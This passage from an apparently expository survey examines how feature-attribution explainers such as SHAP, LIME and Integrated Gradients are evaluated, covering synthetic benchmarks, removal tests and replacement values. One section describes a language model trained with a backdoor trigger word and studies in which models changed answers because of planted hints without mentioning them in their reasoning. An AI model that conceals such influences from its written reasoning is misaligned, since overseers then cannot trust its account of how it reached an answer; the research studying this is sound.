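
The theorem covers explainers that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. A complete explainer's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, a linear explainer gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

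A model with one feature shows a problem with completeness. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives a 20% chance of approval at an income of zero and 60% at the applicant's income of 40,000. With zero as the reference point, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two outputs, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The chance of approval could still be rising at 40,000, or it could have peaked at 35,000 and be falling. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether reporting more income or less would improve the chance of approval.

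Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. Choose any behaviour of the model near the input, and any number. Under their assumptions, some model behaves that way near the input and also receives that number from every complete and linear explainer. Now let a user decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Call the user's chance of recognising a rising model the specificity, and the chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

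specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each and already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the reference inputs include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere and an attribution therefore reveals it.

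Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can also fail outside the worst case, including on models like those people actually train. They prove that for a family of simple one-feature curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. To find the right answer, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and watched the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images, where a feature was a single pixel.

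This does not mean that SHAP calculates Shapley values incorrectly. In the income example, 0.4 correctly measures how far the output is above its value at zero income. The mistake is to use it to describe how the output behaves near 40,000.

Plain gradients do answer that question for a small enough change, but the user still has to know how small. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what else the user must know. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that fit the prediction, then keeps only those that would receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other inputs than the original set.

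By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the model's output may bend sharply very near the input. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative once the user knows the model is simple enough, for example that its gradients and curvature are low or that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the model's stability along with the explanation.

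### Questions that do have correct answers

Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, makes a good case for a version of the view that a true explanation exists and is merely hard to find. Researchers could define a feature's importance as a statistical quantity, such as the average change in the model's output when they shuffle that feature's values. The quantity then has a true value, which an explainer estimates. An explanation is wrong if the estimate is too far off, and judging that error does not require human opinion.

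A question about a model has a correct answer if it specifies what to change, what to compare with and what to measure. For example, each prediction has exact Shapley values once the reference data and the rule for absent features are chosen. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues could calculate these values from all 128 combinations of the seven features, and anyone could then check a faster approximation against them.

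In another case, from Bilodeau and colleagues, an inspector wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect a model, meaning that changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect over 90% of such effects without any false alarms. The only obstacle to finding the correct answer here is the amount of computation, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

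Questions about the data can also have correct answers, but running the model more often does not answer them. Ordinary statistics can test whether age is associated with a disease. It is harder to find out how a change would affect a patient, even though that question also has a correct answer. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending such changes generally requires complete knowledge of the causes at work, which no amount of observational data alone can provide.

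The doctor in the diabetes case could therefore ask a narrower question than whether the patient's weight mattered, such as whether the predicted probability falls if the BMI entry changes from 31.3 to 25 and everything else stays the same. Running the network once more would answer it. The result might differ for a BMI of 28, or if blood pressure fell along with weight, as it might in a real patient. Whether losing weight would protect the patient is a medical question that running the network cannot answer.

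The objection fails when the question is simply how important a feature was. Ghidini's proposal still requires choosing between definitions of importance, and Ghidini leaves open what purpose an explanation should serve. A reference answer requires the same choice. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of part of an input as the output with that part minus the output without it. Under this definition, the reference answer for the bank's rule is 1 for the job and 1 for the deposit. An explainer that correctly returned the Shapley values of ½ and ½ would not match it.

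## Reference answers built from synthetic data, simple models and human annotation

Researchers can evaluate explanations by creating cases in which they know at least part of the correct explanation. They can write the rule that generates the data, set a model's weights by hand, use a model simple enough to read, plant a clue in the data, or ask people to mark the relevant words or regions. Each approach still relies on some assumptions.

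| Reference answer | What is certain | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that generates the data | Which features determined the labels | The trained model learned the same rule |
| Weights set by hand | Everything the model computes | The chosen definition of importance is suitable, and results carry over to trained models |
| Coefficients of a linear model | Everything the model computes | A coefficient measures the feature's importance to one prediction |
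| A planted clue | Where the clue is and which label it goes with | The model relies on the clue and on nothing else |
| Marks made by people | What those people thought relevant | The model relies on the same things |

### Data generated by a known rule

The evaluator invents some features, computes labels from a few of them, trains a model on this data and checks whether an explainer identifies those few features. According to *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), an early benchmark of this kind was based on the reasoning that if the label is a weighted sum of the features, a well-trained model should give each feature its weight in that sum.

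A model trained on synthetic data may not rely on the features used to generate the labels. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, give the example of labels that depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can then predict accurately from C and D, and an explainer that correctly reports this gets a lower score. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a trained network whose decisions did not match the importance scores built into its data. In such a case, a low score could result from errors in the explanation or from what the model learned, and the score alone doesn't show which.

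Agarwal and colleagues try to close this gap with SynthGauss, a generator that produces well-separated clusters of cases. Features are independent within each cluster, and the generator draws a separate list of relevant features and weights for each one. A model therefore cannot substitute one feature for another, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that an accurate model must follow the rule. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object that the proof covers the most accurate possible model, while training usually produces a less accurate one. The independent features also make the data unlike most hospital or bank records.

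As another precaution, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) scores explanations only for cases that the model classified correctly, because a model that gets a case wrong may have used features other than those in the reference answer. This helps, but a model can also get a case right for partly wrong reasons. Katakam's networks reached 84% to 92% accuracy on new cases. On the two harder tasks, they fitted the training data perfectly even though the labels contained random noise, so they must have learned some of that noise.

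Each of the three tasks has 20 features, of which five or six matter. On the linear task, LIME's ranking of the features had an average correlation of 0.70 with the reference, and SHAP's had 0.64. On a task where the labels depend on products of features, SHAP fell to 0.47 and LIME to 0.23. LIME's low score is expected, because it fits a straight line. Katakam's own explainer came first on both tasks, with 0.71 and 0.53. It filters out directions in which the model's gradients are weak across the training data, which clearly helps when at least 14 of the 20 features are noise. Two real datasets had no reference answers, so Katakam used a removal test instead. The new explainer came last of five on one and third on the other, although all five scores were close. Katakam attributes this to the removal test being applied to a ranking averaged over all cases, not to the explanations of single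 cases. Even so, choosing an explainer from the synthetic results would not have helped on the real data.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Lee and colleagues set the weights of their small networks by hand, so they did not have to work out what the models had learned. Each network had one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. The simplest added up weighted features. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancelled the effect of a numerical one. For example, a normal temperature would lower a patient's predicted risk of death unless the patient had just taken a drug that reduces fever. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

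Lee and colleagues used the known answers to find a fault in Captum, a widely used library of explainers. One test network has features that cannot affect its prediction, so an explainer should give them zero importance. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an average error of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to the correct layer and added a normalisation step that the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error fell to zero. This is the most convincing use of a reference answer, because any definition of importance that is true to the model gives zero to a feature with no effect.

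When features do have an effect, the evaluator has to choose how to define each feature's contribution. Suppose a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk by 4 points and the drug cancels this completely. Lee and colleagues compute the reference by removing the drug first and then the temperature, which gives the drug +4 and the temperature −4. The Shapley calculation averages over both orders of adding the features. Adding the temperature first gives the same numbers, but if the drug is added first, neither feature changes the prediction. The averages are +2 for the drug and −2 for the temperature, so the benchmark would mark an exact Shapley explanation as wrong.

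When a rule requires several conditions at once, Lee and colleagues divide the change in output equally among them. In the bank's rule from the previous section, the job and the deposit would get half each, whereas the definition used by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gives them 1 each. Two benchmarks could therefore include the same complete rule but use different reference explanations for it. Reference attributions rest on assumptions, as do the methods surveyed by Sarpong and Commey.

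Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. On the hand-built network with the cancelling feature, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both had an error of about 0.18, but on a network trained to do the same task their error was 0.06. In the hand-built network, the cancellation pushes gradients to zero, so both features get no credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that some gradient remains. On a network where one feature changes another's weight, DeepLIFT did worse on the trained version, with an error of 0.09 compared with zero on the hand-built one. Some of that error may have arisen because the trained network did not follow the rule exactly.

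### A 2026 benchmark, step by step

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply their definition of importance, the change in output when one part of the input changes, to ordinary trained networks. The reference comes from the network's own behaviour, so it holds even if the network is inaccurate or uses the wrong features. Their test on tabular data has five steps:

1. **Data.** Three features each take one of 101 values between 0 and 1. The label is "yes" if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is greater than 0.6.
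2. **Model.** They train a network with three layers of 128 units on about 4 million cases, and its precision and recall both reach 0.98.
3. **Reference.** For each test case, they lower one feature by 0.01 and record the change in the network's output. Such a small step keeps the case within the range of the training data.
4. **Explainers.** They run plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses sampling) and LORE, which derives rules from artificial cases near the real one.
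5. **Score.** They treat the explanation and the reference as shares of a total, take the smaller of the two shares for each feature and add these up. Identical explanations score 1. Shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) score 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8.

| Explainer | Average similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.98 |
| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
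| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

The winning score largely results from the choice of reference. The reference is the effect of a change of 0.01, which is close to what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used zero as the replacement value, so they measured something else.

Two correct explanations can differ greatly. At the point (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), lowering each feature by 0.01 reduces the weighted sum in the rule by 0.0013, 0.0035 and 0.0018, which ranks x₁ last. Setting each feature to zero reduces the sum by 0.49, 0.11 and 0.06, which ranks x₁ first. The similarity between these two explanations is only 0.45.

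For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The reference answer is the change in the model's output when a whole part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an out-of-distribution input. All six explainers scored between 0.29 and 0.38 on similarity, with LIME last. A second score, based on the same reference answers, measures whether the important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. On that score, LIME came first with 0.93, while plain gradients got 0.50, no better than chance. LIME works with segments of the image that separate the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

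They also turned the outlines of the silhouettes into time series. RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, scored highest on these, with a similarity of 0.52. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer is best for every type of data. The results fit that conclusion, but only LIME and KernelSHAP were included in all three tests, and the references and settings differed between tests.

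### Coefficients as the correct answer, and the (0.7, 0.3) objection

OpenXAI also scores explanations of models trained on real data. If the model is a logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues take its coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. On data about applicants for home-equity credit, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored perfectly. The share of top features correctly identified was 91% with LIME, 20% with SHAP and 15% with random numbers.

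These figures do not show that SHAP is nearly worthless, because the test treats the model's coefficients as the correct answer. A linear model's gradient is its list of coefficients, so plain gradients were almost certain to score well. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so an applicant with an average income gets zero for income however large the coefficient is. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies by a distance too, so its perfect score suggests that OpenXAI ran a version without that step.

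Rawal and colleagues object to the six agreement scores that OpenXAI uses, which Krishna and colleagues devised to measure disagreement between explainers. These scores use only the order and sign of the numbers. If a linear model has coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, an explanation that gives exactly those numbers gets a perfect result on all six. The same explanation would also get a perfect result if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although the first feature has 99 times the weight of the second in the first case and almost the same weight in the second. The table adds two scores that also use the size of the numbers.

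| Model's coefficients | Six agreement scores | Mean squared error of (0.7, 0.3) | Similarity of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | Perfect | 0 | 1 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | Unchanged | 0.084 | 0.71 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | Unchanged | 0.273 | 0.80 |

This part of the objection applies to the scores, not the reference answers. The reference answer is different in every row, but the six scores don't reflect the difference. Lee and colleagues use squared error for most of their tests, and it distinguishes the three models. However, squared error would penalise an explanation of (7, 3), which has the right proportions on another scale. Explainers do use different scales, which is a good reason to compare ranks or shares.

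Rawal and colleagues also object that using coefficients as the reference gives every applicant the same correct answer, although the explainers are supposed to explain individual predictions. Evaluators can fix this by choosing a different reference. Katakam's linear task, for example, uses the size of each weight multiplied by the feature's distance from the average, which differs from case to case. Plain gradients would no longer be guaranteed a perfect score against that reference.

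Their remaining complaint, which is harder to answer, is that some benchmarks fix the correct explanation for each input regardless of the model being tested. An explainer then gets the same score for highlighting a region whether or not the model used it.

### Planted clues

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a benchmark of images that show circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The fixed reference is the region the shape covers. The backgrounds are unrelated to the label, so any importance an explanation assigns to them counts as an error. The *xaitimesynth* software (Baer, 2026) does the same for time series by adding a pattern for each class at a recorded place in a background signal.

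The evaluator knows that the background is useless for predicting the label, but doesn't know whether the model needs the whole shape. A network might recognise triangles by one corner. An explainer that highlighted only that corner would be right, but it would score lower on any metric that rewards covering the whole triangle.

Image tests by Lee and colleagues show that the result can be hard to interpret. They trained two kinds of network to recognise shapes on backgrounds that were unrelated to the label. With a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring patches, three explainers put about 95% of the importance inside the shape. With a vision transformer, which can relate distant patches directly, they put 68% to 71% there. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used more of the background, but the explainers may also work less well on transformers.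 When certain shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, the figure for the convolutional network fell to between 50% and 53%. This lower figure may well be accurate, because the background now helped to predict the label.

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen synthetic image benchmarks, some of which deal with this problem better. Yang and Kim pasted objects into scenes, such as a dog into a bedroom, so that one network could learn to name the object and another the scene. The explanations for the two networks should then differ on the same picture. Zhou and colleagues added watermarks, blurring and other changes to images so that a classifier can reach high accuracy only by using them. For example, if labels are assigned at random and only a watermark indicates them, a network that classifies 95%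 of new images correctly must be using the watermark.

A planted shortcut can also produce a reference that is wrong for the model. In Decoy MNIST, a dataset by Ross and colleagues, handwritten digits have a grey patch in the corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The reference answer is the shape of the digit, which a model ought to use. A network trained on these images may use the patch instead, and a faithful explainer would then mark the patch and fail the test. The review found no consensus on how best to evaluate explainers with such datasets, and most of the sixteen papers did not analyse earlier ones.

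### Regions and words marked by people

Human annotations may also fail to match what a model uses, and the evaluator has less control over the data than with synthetic data. An annotator outlines the bird in a photograph or highlights the words that make a film review negative, and the evaluator measures how much of the explanation falls inside the marks. But a network may recognise the bird partly by the branch or water behind it, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does not accept such outlines as correct explanations. Das and colleagues recorded where people looked in pictures to answer questions about them, and models built for the same task did not seem to use the same regions.

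Agreement with human marks therefore measures plausibility. For example, LIME would score lower for listing "Posting" among the words the newsgroup classifier relied on, because no annotator would mark that word.

Human annotations are still useful for checking a model once the evaluator has other reasons to trust the explainer. If a network for X-rays relies on a region that no radiologist would mark, someone should find out why. Lundberg and Lee instead compared SHAP with explanations from people who understood the model. Those explanations describe the model itself, but people can give them only for very simple models.

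### Triggers and hints in language models

Lee and colleagues also built a test for language models. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle" and to reply normally otherwise. This trigger word decides the reply, so it should get most of the importance, even though the model's weights are as hard to read as before. In a version trained very strongly to do this, removing words one at a time gave the trigger a perfect score of 1. Sampled Shapley values scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Removing single words had an advantage, because the trigger is by design the one word whose removal changes the reply. The strong training also damaged the model, which solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from about half. In a more mildly trained version that kept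 its ability, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test this text by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. Then they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In earlier work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 40% to 90% between models. Averaged over the models, hints that appealed to consistency were mentioned in only 36% of cases. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young applied three procedures to the same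 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The switch is good evidence that the hint affected the answer, but it does not show how. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers several possibilities, including a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without the hint being mentioned. In that case, the written steps could be part of how the model reached its answer but an incomplete account of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a keyword search can give credit wrongly, because a model may mention a hint only in a final check, after reasoning without it. A low rate of mentioning the hint therefore shows that the text omits an influence on the answer, while a high rate shows less because it covers only the influences that the researchers planted.

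## Tests that remove features and watch the output

Removal tests do not need a known correct explanation, which few models have. If an explanation ranks glucose first for a diabetes patient, removing the glucose reading should change the prediction more than removing a reading ranked low. But most models cannot accept a missing value, so the evaluator has to choose a replacement, and that choice can determine which explanation method scores best.

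### How the scores are computed

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by importance, using the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature (in an image, perhaps the top 1% of pixels) and record the model's output for its original prediction.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and carry on until the input consists only of replacement values.
4. Plot the output against the number of features replaced and take the area under the curve.

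A small area is a good score because it means the output fell early. The score depends only on the order of the features, not on the size of their attributions.

Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It starts from an input made of replacement values and restores the original features, most important first. A large area under the curve is good because it means the output recovered early.

The two tests can rank the same explainers differently. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) ran both on three image datasets and two networks. The size of the plain gradient had the worst deletion area of all the explainers, 0.28, compared with 0.14 for a version of Integrated Gradients that follows a path produced by an image generator. On insertion, the plain gradient scored slightly better, 0.35 against 0.34.

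For text, an explanation is often just a set of words R with no ranking. DeYoung and colleagues devised two scores for this case, which Shanklin and colleagues write in terms of s, the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the model's prediction depended on the chosen words, and low sufficiency, which means those words were nearly enough to produce the prediction by themselves.

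Suppose a classifier gives the film review "dull, not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative. With words removed, the probability is 0.8 for "not good", 0.6 for "dull, not", 0.6 for "dull" and 0.3 for "good". One explanation picks out "dull" and another picks out "good".

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
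| "good" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

"Good" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it breaks up the phrase "not good". "Dull" scores better on sufficiency, since "good" on its own moves the classifier toward the wrong label.

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The evaluator draws random changes I = (I₁, …, I_N), subtracts each from the input, and compares the change in output with the change that the explanation predicts:

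infidelity = average of [(e₁I₁ + … + e_N I_N) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

A lower infidelity score is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Which score to use therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for.

Two other scores are common for tabular data. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in output when the evaluator adds random noise to the top n features, and higher is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the bottom n, and lower is better. Neither uses a fixed replacement value, but the evaluator has to decide how much noise to add.

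Rawal and colleagues show why that is difficult. Their model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores x₂. The data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). At (2, 2), a correct explanation ranks x₁ first. An explanation that ranks x₂ first gets a PGI of 0, because noise on x₂ never changes the output. The correct explanation gets more than 0 only if the noise pushes x₁ below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about 3 times in 100,000, so the two explanations score almost the same. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the altered points then fall between the clusters, where there are no real data.

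### Out-of-distribution inputs and retraining

A photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey is unlike the images in the network's training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar image, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish the two.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still held most of the information needed for classification, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the first network.

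Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds this comparison into the test:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, and repeat the training five times.
4. Measure accuracy on the matching test set. The explainer whose pixels cause the largest fall wins.

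The controls were a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) did no better than the random ranking on any of three datasets, although all three methods had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, far outperformed the random ranking. The test required 540 altered datasets, which makes it impractical for many evaluators.

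Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the explanation described the original network and not the retrained one. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more of an indicator of whether an explainer finds the dataset's key features. In the table with two glucose columns, an explainer might correctly report that a network uses only the first. After the evaluator removes that column, a retrained network can learn to use the second without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant copy is removed.

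A check by Hooker and colleagues shows the same shift from model to data. They generated 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the 12, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative four. They count this as a success for ROAR because they regard the ranking as completely wrong. But the 12 features share noise with the informative four, and a least-squares model gives the 12 weight to cancel that noise, much as a model uses a thermometer's printed offset. The original model did rely on the 12, so the ranking is only partly wrong about the model, even though it is wrong about the data.

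*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network may learn to recognise. A good explanation could then get a poor score.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring explanations can improve their ROAR scores. Blurring uses only the finished heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal levels. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours did the same in 74 of the comparisons. On ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such side effects,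 the corresponding counts were 78 and 76. The direction was very consistent, although many of the differences were small and the 81 comparisons overlap in data and networks.

They trace the effect to the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than one large gap. Blurred heatmaps mark larger connected patches for removal, so they score better on these tests.

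The same effect may have helped the two successful methods in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Their random control also removed scattered pixels, and a random rectangle might have been much harder to beat.

Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve while an explanation loses all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two coin flips. Depending on the model, the explanation ranks either the first or the second flip highest, and the test removes that flip. If it removes the second flip, the label can still be predicted from the first. A fixed explanation that always ranks the first flip highest makes the test always remove the only feature that predicts the label. Accuracy then drops to chance and the score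 improves, even though the explanation is the same for every model.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

Replacement values can cause problems other than out-of-distribution inputs. The model f = 3x₁ + x₂ is simple enough to behave predictably on any input. At the point (1, 5), its output is 8, and there are only two ways to rank its features. The table shows how both rankings score when the replacement values are zeros and when they are the features' averages, 0 and 4.5.

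| Replacement values | Ranked first | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 8, 3, 0 | **7** | **9** |
| (0, 0) | x₁ | 8, 5, 0 | 9 | 7 |
| (0, 4.5) | x₂ | 8, 7.5, 4.5 | 13.75 | 11.25 |
| (0, 4.5) | x₁ | 8, 5, 4.5 | **11.25** | **13.75** |

The first deletion area is (8 + 3)/2 + (3 + 0)/2 = 7, and the others are calculated the same way. If removed features are replaced with zeros, the deletion test favors ranking x₂ first. If they are replaced with averages, it favors ranking x₁ first, because x₂'s value of 5 is far from zero but close to its average of 4.5. The insertion test favors the same ranking as deletion in each case, so running both tests would not show the evaluator that the result depends on the replacement values.

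For any linear model, ranking features by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) gives the best deletion score, where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the feature's value and rᵢ its replacement value. In this example, Integrated Gradients with a starting point of zero gives the attributions (3, 5), so its ranking scores best when the evaluator replaces features with zeros. SHAP with averages as its reference gives (3, 0.5), so its ranking scores best when the evaluator uses averages. Both methods calculate their attributions correctly, but the one whose reference values match the evaluator's replacement values scores better.

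Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove two propositions about linear models that make a similar point. The first states that when removed features are replaced with zero, methods that rank features by weight times value get the lowest deletion area. These methods include Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which covers one region at a time and records the change in output) and RISE. The proposition is correct, although a sum in the printed proof has its terms in reverse order.

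The second proposition is that plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best when the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. This order is backwards. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest area. In the example above, starting with x₁ gives average outputs of 8, 9.5 and 10 and an area of 18.5, while starting with x₂ gives 8, 8.5 and 10 and an area of 17.5. Plain gradients rank x₁ first, so they do worse. They would do best if the evaluator subtracted the noise. The proposition's main lesson still holds after this correction, which is that the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but also on the feature values when features are set to zero.

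Picard and colleagues found the same instability on real networks. They ran more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and calculated deletion scores with several replacement values, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially depending on the value. An evaluator could therefore pick a value that favours a particular explainer, deliberately or not.

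Insertion rankings looked much more stable across 11 replacement values on the same network, a ResNet50. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours explainers that restore a recognisable image in the fewest steps. Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness. Insertion was also somewhat less stable on a vision transformer.

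Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to cancel the effect of the replacement value, but the effect remains in the linear example. With zeros as replacement values, the difference is +2 for ranking x₂ first and −2 for ranking x₁ first. With averages, it is −2.5 and +2.5, respectively. Picard and colleagues also found that the difference was unstable on ImageNet when they included replacement values that remove more information than those in the original study.

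A good replacement value should remove the information in a region without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual values, those that do better at one do worse at the other. Many are also not neutral, because the network assigned a class with high confidence to images made up only of replacement values.

Filling the removed region with an image generator produces more natural pictures, but the generator can put back what the evaluator removed. Picard and colleagues use Ribeiro's example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation marks the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generator adds snow again because the surroundings suggest it. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation gets a bad score. In another of their examples, one explanation method marked pixels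 that looked random and another marked a coherent region. The generator restored a similar image in both cases, so both methods got the same deletion score.

One proposal is to make a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser starts with the typical frequency content of natural photographs and adjusts the image until activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible. The network's final output then comes almost entirely from constants that do not depend on the image. The evaluator uses pixels from this one image to replace pixels in every photograph. The images made for nine networks were visibly different, which supports the view that black or grey is not equally neutral for all of them.

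This image removed more information for a given distance from the training data than the standard values did. Some of that advantage came from how the image was made, because the optimiser had pushed the network's internal activity towards zero and both measurements depend on that activity. The optimiser may also stop at an imperfect image. Even a perfect one would be neutral only as a whole, since a photograph with half its pixels replaced can still contain edges and textures that the network responds to.

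### Metrics that share an explainer's objective

A removal test changes inputs and measures the output, and so do many explainers. Rawal and colleagues show that this overlap can settle the result in advance. They consider metrics that test how well an explanation predicts the model's output on altered inputs n near the original input x:

error = average over n of [m(n) − (m(x) + e₁(n₁ − x₁) + … + e_N(n_N − x_N))]²

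Here m is the model, and the expression in round brackets is a linear prediction with the attributions as slopes. For any choice of altered inputs, one can define an explainer that finds the attributions with the smallest error, so no other explainer can score better on that metric.

Several well-known explainers are close to this search when the altered inputs are chosen in a particular way. If the inputs come from adding random noise to x, the search corresponds to LIME, and as the noise shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the plain gradient. If the inputs come from swapping features for their averages, with suitable weights, the search corresponds to SHAP. The evaluator's choice of altered inputs therefore determines which explainer scores best.

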